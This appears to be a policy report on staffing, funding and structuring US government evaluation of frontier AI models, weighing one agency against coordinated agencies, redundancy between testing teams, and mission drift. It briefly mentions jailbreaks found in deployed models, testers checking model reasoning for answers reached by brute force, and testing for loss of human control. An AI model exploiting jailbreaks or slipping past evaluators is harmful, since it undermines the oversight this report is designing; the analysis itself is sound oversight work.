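| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million | Not listed separately |

IFP budgets about $350,000 for each technical employee, which covers a salary at the $195,200 limit for most federal staff, plus benefits, offices and administration. At that rate, CAISSI's $10 million appropriation covers 28 people, very close to its current staff, with almost nothing left for computing. The $20 million a year in the House bill would not fund even the smaller version, though the president's 2027 request of $27 million would barely cover it.

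Developing tests and standards is the most expensive of the four tasks, costing nearly twice as much as following AI progress and running the tests. IFP seems optimistic in expecting the cost of writing tests to fall. It reasons that a finished test can last for many years, so its builders can move to other work. Egan and colleagues describe a set of PhD-level science questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36 per cent in 2023. A successor scored 77 per cent the next year, and GPT-5 scored 85 per cent in 2025. If a test stops separating strong models from weak ones in about two years, its builders will have to return to test writing almost at once.

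IFP also thinks other agencies could help write some of the tests, particularly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security already have specialists. So even a fully funded CAISSI would get some of its expertise from other agencies.

Egan and colleagues separately estimated a budget of $59.2 million a year for a staff of 100. The staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts, and 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. Ten more would look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and five would follow risks from foreign adversaries. The remaining 45 would handle information security, management, liaison, law and other work. Staff would cost $34.2 million, contracts, grants, events and travel $20 million, and computing $5 million.

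The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year, so three think tanks with different politics have proposed roughly the same range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because IFP checked its staffing against the British institute, among others, and the America First brief also uses foreign institutes as its yardstick. The proposals show that Washington could have an institute like Britain's for about the same price, but not that this size is right for a country where most of the frontier developers are based. IFP calculates that CAISSI would get $850 million a year if Washington spent the same share of its total budget on testing as London does.

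### Pay, and the ways around the limit

The America First brief compares the $195,200 salary limit with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Senior officials can earn up to $250,600, but few technical posts qualify. New recruits may also have to sell shares in their former employer. For someone leaving a fast-growing AI company, that could cost more than the lost salary.

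Paying 100 testers $500,000 instead of $195,200 would add about $30 million a year to the salary bill. That is a lot for CAISSI, though very little for the federal government. The main obstacles are legal and political, because Congress would have to allow testers to earn more than twice as much as a cabinet secretary's deputy.

Britain's experience suggests that the government may not need to go that far. In 2025 the British institute advertised pay packages of up to £145,000 for its most senior researchers, about $195,000, which is almost exactly the American limit. It still recruited more than 100 technical staff in a city where Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices. Good computers, early access to models and a prime minister who reads the results presumably helped, and an agency that offered higher pay without them might do worse.

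American managers have several ways to hire faster or pay more.

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Skips most of the ranking rules for AI posts, until 2028 | The salary limit still applies |
| Bonuses | An extra 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval | Total pay can't pass $250,600 |
| Critical position pay | Pay above that ceiling | The personnel office has to extend it to the post |
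| Intergovernmental loans | Staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded laboratories, sometimes with shared costs | Excludes people employed by AI companies |
| Tech Force | Technologists for one or two years, recruited centrally | They leave soon after learning the job |
| Special government employees | Up to 130 days' work a year without giving up a private job | Conflicts of interest |

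The personnel office announced Tech Force in December 2025, with places for 1,000 fellows at a time. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Registering interest takes little effort, and few of those people have probably tested a frontier model, but the response suggests that at least some technologists would work for the government. The plan was to send 30 to 40 fellows to most large agencies, which would make each of those teams larger than all of CAISSI.

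But each agency has to pay its own fellows, and CAISSI has no spare money. The America First brief suggests that Congress give the programme $50 million, enough to cover a third of each fellow's salary. The June executive order directed the personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through Tech Force, so CAISSI would have to compete with other agencies for the best of them.

The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside experts the government can call on when needed. A reserve suits a small coordinating office because the office could call in a virologist for one model and a banking specialist for the next. If reservists served under the 130-day rule, each could work through about six 30-day testing windows a year, at roughly 21 working days per window.

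Many of the best experts work for the companies whose models need testing. A reservist from OpenAI should not test OpenAI's models or those of a competitor such as Anthropic. Because there are only about five frontier developers, these two rules would exclude most of the industry's own experts. A reserve would have to draw mainly on universities, security firms and former employees who had sold their shares.

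### What the other agencies can spare

A coordinating office would go first to the NSA, whose AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon. But the June directives already gave the NSA other tasks, and the center is also lending experts to a study of how to run commercial models on the government's most secret networks. These jobs all need much the same people, so a coordinator's request would take them away from work the president has ordered.

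The Energy Department's laboratories have more capacity to lend staff. They employ thousands of scientists, have tested models before, and were the first to run frontier models in classified settings. Three of them have the government's deepest expertise in nuclear weapons. A new agency would struggle to hire people with the same expertise at any salary, so the case for borrowing staff is very strong on weapons questions.

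Classified computing is scarce elsewhere in the government. In 2025 Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its secret networks. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Pentagon with as much computing power of that kind. The testing site proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would need at least 128 advanced chips, while companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands. A coordinator without its own secure computer would therefore depend heavily on the Energy Department's laboratories, and would have to wait behind their weapons research and the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

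CISA is the least able to lend experts. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that it had lost about a third of its workforce, and Horizon noted in June that it was on its third acting director. IFP found that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, although CISA's job is to protect critical infrastructure from such models. In October, Geller (2026) found no sign of CISA in the White House's new AI task force either, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. House Democrats have proposed a law that would make the agency assess the workforce it needs, similar to the reviews military services carry out, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. An assessment would be useful, but it would not replace the analysts who left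 last year.

Agencies could also pay CAISSI for tests or lend it staff free of charge, but IFP concludes that such arrangements would not be enough even for its $26 million version. That is a strong reason to doubt that coordination can replace hiring. The borrowed experts would bring valuable knowledge of weapons and infrastructure, but testing also needs people who can get the best performance out of a model, and the government has hardly any of them outside the NSA and a few laboratories.

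### Brussels and Tokyo

The European Union and Japan have each tried something close to one of the two American options. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to the large agency. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so it can demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine the developer.

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. The office employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, and it also promotes European AI and enforces other parts of the law, so only a minority of its staff test models. It hires on the Commission's pay scales and normally recruits only EU citizens. This rules out most of the British institute's staff, who already know the work and live two hours away by train.

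The AI Office therefore relies partly on outside experts, although it has the legal power to demand access to developers' models. In 2025 it sought contractors, for about €9 million, to build tests for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. The law also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 as a small secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It is probably the closest foreign example of a coordinating body. It works with about a dozen ministries and agencies and has no regulatory powers. Its early publications were mostly useful guides to help others with evaluation and red-teaming, rather than findings about particular frontier models, as one would expect from a small team without much computing power.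 Japan's national AI plan of December 2025 called for a larger institute, so the government seems to have decided that even a coordinating body needs more experts of its own.

### How many testers one model needs

Neither IFP nor CNAS says how many skilled people a single evaluation takes, but CAISI's record allows a rough guess. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If 25 people had spent two years working only on 40 of them, each evaluation would have taken 15 months of one person's time. The true figure is probably lower, because the same people also wrote standards and advised other agencies.

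Evaluating fifteen new models a year once each would then take 19 people. If every model needed separate evaluations for hacking, biology and safeguards, it would take 56. CAISSI could just about manage one evaluation per model if it dropped all its other work. Three per model would take about as many people as the technical team in the CNAS plan, which has 55 evaluators and subject experts.

Much of that time goes on work that sounds simple. IFP explains that a model's score depends on the software around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the one that gives the best score. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or found the answer by trying every option. When the model fails, they have to check that the question wasn't faulty.

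AI agents can now take over much of this work. Egan and colleagues put GPT-5's limit in 2025 at software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and the best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent can build practice networks, test set-ups overnight and pick out unusual passages in a long transcript for a human to read. No published figure shows how much time this saves government testers. If it saved half, the heavier programme would need 28 people, about as many as CAISSI has.

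Using agents would save testers time but raise computing costs. IFP's formula allots a little under $6 million of its $84 million to computing, and a centre that relied on agents would probably need a much larger share. The centre would also have to choose whose agents to use. The most capable ones come from the companies whose models it would be testing, and a model might be poor at detecting flaws that it shares. Testers could have one company's agent check another's model and recheck a sample by hand, though this would use up some of the time saved.

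AI agents help least with knowledge that only a few people with security clearances have. An agent can mark a thousand answers about growing a virus against a list of correct ones. But someone who knows which steps real weapons programmes have failed at still has to write the list, and that person probably works at a weapons laboratory and has other duties.

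## One evaluator or several: how each arrangement errs

A single agency could put its best people on one thorough evaluation, instead of using scarce experts to test the same model twice for the same danger. But if that evaluation missed something, no other team would be able to notice. Political scientists and economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, mostly in other parts of government.

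### Spare parts in government

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau opened an article with the story of an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other parts of the plane to compensate. Landau thought public agencies could learn from this, although the standard doctrine in public administration was that "duplication and overlap are wasteful". In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran quotes the arithmetic behind the case for redundancy. If one system fails once in 100 times, two independent systems both fail once in 10,000, and three all fail once in a million.

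Landau also warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The warning applies well to AI testing, because nobody knows in advance what a new model can do. Testers have no answer key to check their results against, and the nearest substitute is another team's results.

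*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell 2006) applied the argument to the intelligence agencies after September 11. *Agencies as Adversaries* (Farber and O'Connell 2016) restates the case that competing agencies may work harder and more creatively, and that one can correct another's mistakes. Overlap may also protect against groupthink and make it harder for an industry to win over its regulator. O'Connell also acknowledged drawbacks, including duplicated spending and lost cooperation. The 9/11 Commission had found that rivalry among the intelligence agencies damaged national security. Model testing, at least, allows both competition and cooperation, because agencies can test separately and share their results afterwards.

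### Misses and false alarms

A tester can go wrong in two ways, by passing a dangerous model (a miss) or by flagging a safe one (a false alarm). Adding a second tester can make one of these errors rarer and the other more common. The comparison with an airliner is therefore incomplete, because a spare engine protects against one kind of failure.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses the problem for organisations that choose among projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, with the opposite result. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applies it to NASA, which could launch an unsafe space shuttle or ground a safe one.

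Suppose a tester catches 70 per cent of dangerous models, misses the other 30 per cent, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. (These error rates, and those in the examples that follow, are illustrative.) Suppose a second tester is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If a flag from either is enough, a dangerous model escapes only when both miss it, so misses fall to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. But a safe model has to pass both testers, so false alarms rise to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 per cent. If both testers have to flag a model, false alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, but misses rise to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51 per cent.

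| Testers | Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Its flag decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two | Either can flag | 9% | 19% |
| Two | Both must flag | 51% | 1% |
| Three | Two must agree | 22% | 3% |

The best rule depends partly on how many models are dangerous. At 15 models a year, the government would test 75 in five years. If five of them were dangerous, a single tester would miss 1.5 on average and flag seven safe ones. Two testers, either of which could flag a model, would miss about 0.5 and flag about 13 safe ones. The second tester would catch roughly one more dangerous model in five years and raise six more false alarms. It is clearly worth adding if a false alarm means a few days of retesting, but much harder to justify if every flag takes a model offline worldwide for 18 days.

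In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also considered how many committee members should have to agree when each extra evaluation costs money. In the example, three testers with a two-vote rule make fewer errors of both kinds than a single tester. The government could call in the third tester only when the first two disagree, which would happen about three times a year at these rates.

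### Half the budget, or the same blind spot

Adding a second team may take people and computers from the first, an effect not counted so far. If splitting the budget cuts each team's detection rate from 70 to 50 per cent, two independent teams together miss 25 per cent of dangerous models when a flag from either is enough. That is still slightly better than the 30 per cent that one well-funded team misses.

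This small advantage disappears if the teams make the same mistakes. Suppose they share a blind spot in half of cases, so the second team misses whatever the first one misses. In those cases they miss 50 per cent, the same as either would alone. In the other half they miss 25 per cent, so the average is 37.5 per cent, and the government would have done better with a single team. The same is true whenever the two teams share a blind spot in more than a fifth of cases.

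Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's whom Doran cites, argued that spare parts can help even if they are not completely independent. The arithmetic supports him as long as the second team has its own money. Two fully funded teams that share a blind spot in half of cases would miss 19.5 per cent, well below the 30 per cent for one team.

AI testers can easily acquire the same blind spots. If the NSA and CAISI both run the same classified benchmark, they will both miss a danger that it doesn't cover. They may also use the same software to get the best performance out of a model, or the same AI agent to read its transcripts. So it can be worth choosing a second team for its different methods, even if it is less skilled. If the first team misses 30 per cent of dangers, a second team that catches only 40 per cent, but makes unrelated mistakes, would cut the share missed by both to 18 per cent.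 A second team as skilled as the first, but with the same methods and exactly the same mistakes, would leave it at 30 per cent.

### Testers who count on each other

An official who knows that another agency is checking the same model might work less hard. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make and can leave the work to one another. Suppose a tester catches 70 per cent of dangers when it works hard and 40 per cent when it eases off. If two testers both ease off, together they miss 36 per cent, so the government pays for two testers and gets a worse result than it would from one diligent tester, which would miss 30 per cent.

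In Ting's model, as Doran summarises it, a second agency makes success more likely only when each agency has a moderate chance of succeeding and effort is a small burden. Competition is most attractive to Congress when the agencies' goals differ greatly from its own. If they already agree with Congress, adding another may achieve nothing or even make matters worse.

Frontier model testing meets these conditions only in part. A good team may have a moderate chance of finding a hidden danger, but looking for it takes weeks of skilled work. An agency with other emergencies would be tempted to run the easy tests and rely on its partner for the rest. A coordinator could discourage this by occasionally sending both agencies a model with a planted weakness to see which of them found it. Ting's alternative to a second agency is the power to replace one that performs badly. The government could replace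 a contractor fairly easily, but it is very unlikely to replace the NSA.

### Several agencies, one look

A coordinating body can involve several agencies and still have only one of them test for each danger. In the earlier 30-day example, the NSA tested a model for hacking, a weapons laboratory tested it for biological dangers, and CISA judged what the hacking results meant for hospitals. If the NSA's team had missed a way of breaking into networks, nobody else would have been looking for it.

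To get an independent second evaluation, the coordinator would need another hacking team, perhaps at CAISI, to start at the same time and work alone until both teams had reported. Joint testing of the kind TRAINS was set up to do brings together people with different knowledge and may well produce a better test, but it gives only one result.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, generally prefer coordinating agencies to merging them, because coordination can keep useful overlap. For example, if the regulator of offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig may still find the fault. Perrow likewise thought homeland security needed diverse units with central coordination instead of central control. But the Coast Guard has its own inspectors, whereas a second AI testing team might have to recruit from the first,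 which would make the argument for overlap much weaker.

A single new agency would avoid splitting the experts, and it could still set up two teams that worked separately. The teams would share a secure building and computers, which would save money, but they would also share a boss. Farber and O'Connell describe how the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration was ready in 2011 to approve the sale of an emergency contraceptive to all ages without a prescription, because there was good evidence that it was safe. The Secretary of Health and Human Services ordered the commissioner to refuse, and the commissioner complied. A federal judge later found strong signs of improper political influence and ordered the agency to allow the sales. The head of an AI agency could overrule one of its teams in the same way, and a court would probably never hear of it.

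Congress might also create a new agency but fail to consolidate the testers. According to Doran, much of the overlap in American government comes from congressional committees that protect and expand their own programmes. The financial reform of 2010 added new agencies and programmes on top of old ones. A new AI agency might therefore open alongside the NSA's testers, leaving the country with two evaluators by accident. That could turn out well, but nobody would have chosen the two teams for their different methods, and they would compete for the same recruits.

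### The NSA as author and judge of the test

Under the June executive order, the NSA helps write the benchmark and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this weakens the credibility of the whole framework.

The objection is stronger because the NSA decides which models are covered before any other agency tests them. If the NSA wrongly leaves a model out, the order gives its developer no reason to hand it over for 30 days, and the other agencies may never see it. Suppose the NSA's screening picks out 80 per cent of dangerous models, and two good teams then catch 91 per cent of those. The teams therefore catch 73 per cent of all dangerous models, only slightly more than one team would catch without screening. Adding ten more teams at the second stage could not raise the total above 80 per cent.

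An agency that writes a test and then applies it will also find it hard to notice what the test leaves out. If the benchmark didn't cover power station control systems, a model that excelled at attacking them could score below the threshold, and the NSA would have no test result to suggest a problem.

The people who built a test know its weaknesses best, and the NSA's director has to consult other officials before deciding. Those officials can question the NSA's results, but they would have to find any mistake without test results of their own.

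The Federation would bring in federally funded laboratories as assessors, and accepts that this would take extra time and resources. If the laboratories could only rerun the NSA's benchmark, they would catch mistakes in running it but not gaps in what it covers. They would need to write some tests of their own to find those gaps, and somebody would have to be willing to change the benchmark when those tests found a danger it had missed.

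### When evaluators disagree

Governments rarely publish two sets of results for the same model. One exception is the joint report that the American and British institutes published in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute used its own set of hacking challenges. The model did slightly worse than the best of the other models in the comparison on the American set, but better than all of them on the British institute's apprentice-level challenges. Both results could be correct, since the challenges were different, but an official who read only one would have had a misleading idea of how the model compared with the others.

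The June shutdown might be a more serious case, but without CAISSI's results outsiders can't tell whether its testers missed the jailbreak that Amazon reported, found it and thought it minor, or were testing for something else.

A coordinator that receives two different results can easily combine them badly. Suppose the NSA gets a model through six hard networks out of ten, and CAISI gets it through only two of the same ten. Reporting the average, four, would understate what the model can do, because the NSA has shown that it can get through six and an attacker may discover the same set-up. Unless something was wrong with the NSA's test, the coordinator should report the higher score. Voting would also be a mistake, because if one team gets a model to do something dangerous, the model can do it, even if two other teams failed. The two-out-of-three rule is more suitable for questions of judgement,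 such as whether the test networks resemble those of a real hospital.

On those questions the coordinator has to consider who knows most, as American intelligence agencies found after 2002. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought they were for ordinary rockets. The classified assessment recorded the disagreement. The public version mentioned only that most specialists took the first view and "some" the second, so readers could not tell that the minority included the government's best experts on centrifuges. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

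Sometimes a warning does not reach the people who decide. The night before the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

A rule that sends disagreements to a higher official makes them harder to overlook. Farber and O'Connell cite guidance on drone strikes that the Obama administration released in 2016. The Pentagon or the CIA could go ahead with a strike if the leaders and top lawyers of the national security agencies agreed that it was lawful and appropriate, but the president had to decide if they disagreed. They note that such a rule could change how the agencies deal with one another. An agency might hide its doubts to keep the decision away from the president, or exaggerate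 them to get the president involved. A testing coordinator could make both tactics harder by collecting each agency's written findings and raw results before any agency had seen the others'.

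## How evaluation bodies drift from their purpose

The error rates in these examples are for testers who spend their time looking for dangerous models. Over several years, a testing body may start spending much of that time on something else. This mission drift can happen without anyone choosing it.

Evaluation bodies usually drift in one of three ways. A body with conflicting goals may favour the one that is easier to measure or that politicians reward. A body may also take on related work until that work outgrows the original job. Or the department that houses it may steer it towards the department's own aims.

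### Why the measurable goal wins

The US Forest Service has to produce timber and protect wildlife on the same land. Logs are easy to count, but rare animals are not, because they hide. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) argues that an agency in this position will neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the agency's staff are honest and independent of industry, because Congress and the president reward the results they can see. As timber became more valuable, the Forest Service allowed logging in areas it had earlier protected. Congress responded with the Wilderness Act of 1964, under which only Congress can create or abolish wilderness areas.

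A testing body has a similar problem. People can count the reports it delivers within 30 days but not the dangers it overlooks. Because a thorough search takes longer, the 45 yearly deadlines in the earlier example would reward agencies for quick, shallow tests.

A strong sense of purpose gives some protection against drift, but in *Bureaucracy* (1989) the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. His examples, in a passage quoted in Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), include admirals who made their careers on aircraft carriers and have little interest in minesweepers. Similarly, if a testing centre is staffed mostly by hackers, they might have little interest in virology.

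### Why unclear goals weaken effort

Governments seldom pay bonuses for results, so officials often work hard for the sake of their reputation, which can bring a promotion or a better job elsewhere. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, start with a simple case:

result = talent + effort + luck.

Employers see only the result and use it to estimate talent. They expect some effort and allow for it, so hard work fools nobody, but an official who slackens will look less able than they are. How much an official gains from working harder depends on the weight employers give to the result:

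weight = variance of talent ÷ (variance of talent + variance of luck).

The weight is one half if talent and luck vary equally, and it falls to one quarter if the variance of luck is three times that of talent. Effort then halves too, if the burden of an extra hour's work rises in proportion to the hours already worked.

When people have several tasks, their effort also depends on which task others are watching. Tirole gives the example of students who can study mathematics or Latin. If universities look only at mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. A poor Latin grade then shows little about ability, so universities are right to ignore it, and students keep neglecting Latin. Testers could come to focus on hacking in the same way, simply because their managers and future employers pay attention to hacking results.

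*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999) finds that giving a government agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission each official is pursuing. Suppose half of a centre's staff look for dangers and half help American companies with technical standards, but outsiders can't tell who does which. A thin safety report might come from a poor tester or from a good one who was busy with standards. Outsiders will therefore give less credit for a good report and less blame for a bad one, so staff gain less by working hard at either job. Specialised staff and a recognised profession both help, because they make it clearer what each person is trying to do.

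The model leaves out people who care about the work itself, as many testers who turned down AI company salaries presumably do. In its general version, better information also doesn't always increase effort. Still, the model suggests that the administration's decision in June 2026 to stop the Commerce centre publishing its assessments has a drawback, because outside employers can no longer see who does good work there.

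The statistical evidence broadly supports the theory. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, compared 144 federal agencies using performance scores from 2002 to 2008. According to a review of his book published by the Cato Institute, regulators that also had other jobs scored 32 per cent lower than those that only regulated. The White House budget office ran the scoring, so the executive branch was rating its own agencies. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) later found that much of the harm came when an agency had to support and restrain the same people or companies. Having many tasks did less harm when they didn't conflict in this way.

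### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had that conflict from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. It could point to each new reactor as a success, but nobody could see the accidents its rules had prevented.

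The commission tried to manage the conflict itself. In 1961 it gave regulation its own director, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different site. But the same commissioners still supervised both halves, and critics continued to attack the rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants. By 1973 the commission was asking Congress to separate the two by law.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission opened the following January, and the development work went to a separate agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

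The split removed the conflict from the regulator's legal duties but did not immediately change its habits. Many of its staff had come from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

Critics later complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was responsible only for safety, had little reason to avoid delay. In 2024 Congress ordered it to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters call these changes a correction, while opponents see a return to the Atomic Energy Commission's old duty to promote nuclear power. An AI agency responsible only for safety could expect the same argument the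 first time it flagged a model that turned out to be safe.

### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance collecting oil and gas royalties with its scientific work. The new agency leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the money.

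In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar blamed the Minerals Management Service's "three distinct and conflicting missions" and split the agency into three offices, one to collect revenue, one to manage leasing and one to enforce safety.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, concludes that conflicting goals only partly explain what went wrong at the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The theory seems to fit, since revenue is easy to count and blowouts are rare, but many of the revenue staff worked in Colorado, far from the officials in Louisiana who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. Politicians also wanted more oil. In the 1990s Congress came close to abolishing the MMS, then in 1995 passed a law to encourage drilling in deep water. More leases and revenue helped to secure the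 agency's future, and splitting up an agency does not change what politicians reward.

The split didn't last either. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged leasing and safety again in the new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) gives duplicated management and computer systems as reasons, and keeps revenue collection separate. It also attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to the MMS's structure. That understates the old agency's failings, because the presidential commission on the spill also criticised its oversight and recommended an independent safety body. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators after the spill have warned that recombining the agencies could weaken safety and environmental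 oversight.

Seven weeks later, the new administration's acting director was about to leave for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials leave single-purpose regulators for industry too, so the move is weak evidence about the merger. The legal history is more useful. Salazar split the MMS by a secretary's order, and another secretary reversed most of the split the same way, whereas reuniting the Atomic Energy Commission would take an act of Congress.

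### The CIA's turn to covert action

The CIA grew out of the Central Intelligence Group, which had started with borrowed staff. Congress created the agency in 1947 to coordinate and evaluate intelligence from other departments. The law also let the National Security Council assign it "other functions and duties" related to intelligence. The law did not mention covert action, and the agency's own lawyer advised that autumn that Congress had not authorised any.

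In December the council ordered the CIA to run secret propaganda anyway, and the agency helped the Christian Democrats in Italy's election the following April. In June 1948 a broader directive added sabotage and support for foreign resistance groups. The office that did this work had 302 staff in 1949. By 1952 it had 2,812, plus 3,142 contract workers overseas, and its annual budget had risen from $4.7 million to $82 million, according to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s.

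The CIA expanded into covert operations because others wanted them done and it had secrecy, money and a vague clause in its charter, which made it a convenient place for them. Its director had doubts, and the State Department wanted the operations but preferred that somebody else run them. Wilson found that agencies often refuse new tasks, as J. Edgar Hoover did when he kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades. In 1963 Truman complained in a newspaper article that the CIA had strayed from its original purpose, although his own council had ordered it to run covert operations.

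Starting small therefore gives little protection against drift. A small AI testing office with cleared staff, a secure computer and early access to every leading model would be a convenient place to send other work. The Pentagon might ask it to choose models for military use, or an intelligence agency might ask which models would be best for attacking a foreign network. Each request could be reasonable, but together they could leave little time for testing.

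### Growth and safety at Commerce

Commerce supports American AI companies while its centre looks for dangers in their products, the combination that Carrigan found most harmful. A harsh report on a Chinese model would suit the department's growth mission because it might help American companies win customers, whereas a harsh report on an American model would work against that mission. The department could encourage the centre to spend more time on Chinese models without ordering anyone to ignore a danger.

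The clearest interference so far came from the White House, which removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. Moving the centre out of Commerce would not have protected him. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

The other departments that could host the centre also have their own aims. The Energy Department works with AI companies on supercomputing and wants to use their models in science. The Department of War is a customer of these companies, and the State Department may want foreign governments to buy American technology. Energy has the best case on weapons expertise, but the centre would still need legal protection from its new host.

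### Hacking and biology

Hacking tests have an advantage in any competition for staff because it is clear whether the model retrieved the flag. A serious biology test may require volunteers to attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, and the result may still be unclear.

Suppose a centre has 20 testers, and one person needs a year to complete a hacking evaluation and two years to complete a biology evaluation. If everyone works on hacking, the centre completes 20 evaluations a year. If half the staff work on biology, it completes ten on hacking and five on biology, a quarter fewer in total. A congressional committee that counted evaluations would think the centre had become less productive.

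The June executive order adds to the pressure, because only cyber capabilities make a model "covered" and two of the three lead agencies specialise in cybersecurity. No published figures show that biology has lost testers as a result, and an emphasis on hacking may be right for 2026. It would become drift if biology became the main danger and staff were still assigned mostly to hacking.

### Working for the intelligence services

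Testers need intelligence agencies to tell them what foreign attackers are trying to do. But an intelligence agency that learns how to jailbreak a model may want to use the method against foreign users before anyone tells the developer. A testing body that depends on the agency for staff, computers and clearances will find it hard to object.

NIST, the Commerce centre's parent, had a similar experience. In 2006 it published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, and included a method the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that whoever had chosen the method's constants might be able to predict its output. In 2013 journalists reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST dropped the method in 2014. An outside panel then advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's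 advice and reject it when necessary.

Secrecy makes this kind of influence harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security classifications expand when nobody defines their limits, so they want disclosure rules in place before the first classified finding. Those rules should also cover findings that embarrass the government, because officials may be tempted to classify such findings even when an attacker couldn't use them.

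### Remedies, and where they fit

Separating promotion from testing would help the Commerce centre most. Congress could keep the officials who promote AI exports from controlling the centre's budget, appointments or reports. The testers would still need close technical contact with developers, and Carrigan warns that separating conflicting jobs can cause coordination failures. Such separation would be harder in a coordinating body, because its borrowed staff belong to agencies with other goals. Biber points out that a body created to reconcile single-purpose agencies takes on all their conflicts.

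A new agency would benefit more from a narrow statute than a small coordinating body would, since it would have the money and staff to expand. Congress could require it to test every covered model for hacking, biological risks and loss of human control, and leave out any clause permitting "other functions". A narrow list could miss the next threat, so Congress could let the agency add a risk after publicly explaining why, but not drop one. Someone would also need to check that the agency obeyed any ban on unrelated work. The National Security Act of 1947 barred the CIA from internal security work, but the CIA began spying on American anti-war activists in 1967, and the public didn't find out until 1974.

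Sunset clauses end a body or a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. They suit a temporary coordinating office, because somebody has to compare its work with its original purpose before renewing it. They suit a large agency less well, since specialists may not leave secure jobs for one that could disappear in five years, and companies might delay cooperating in the hope that it does. A sunset clause can even cause drift. The MMS became more attached to revenue after Congress threatened to abolish it, and a testing body close to its end date might likewise avoid findings that would upset its supporters. It may be better to put the end date on each extra task than on the body.

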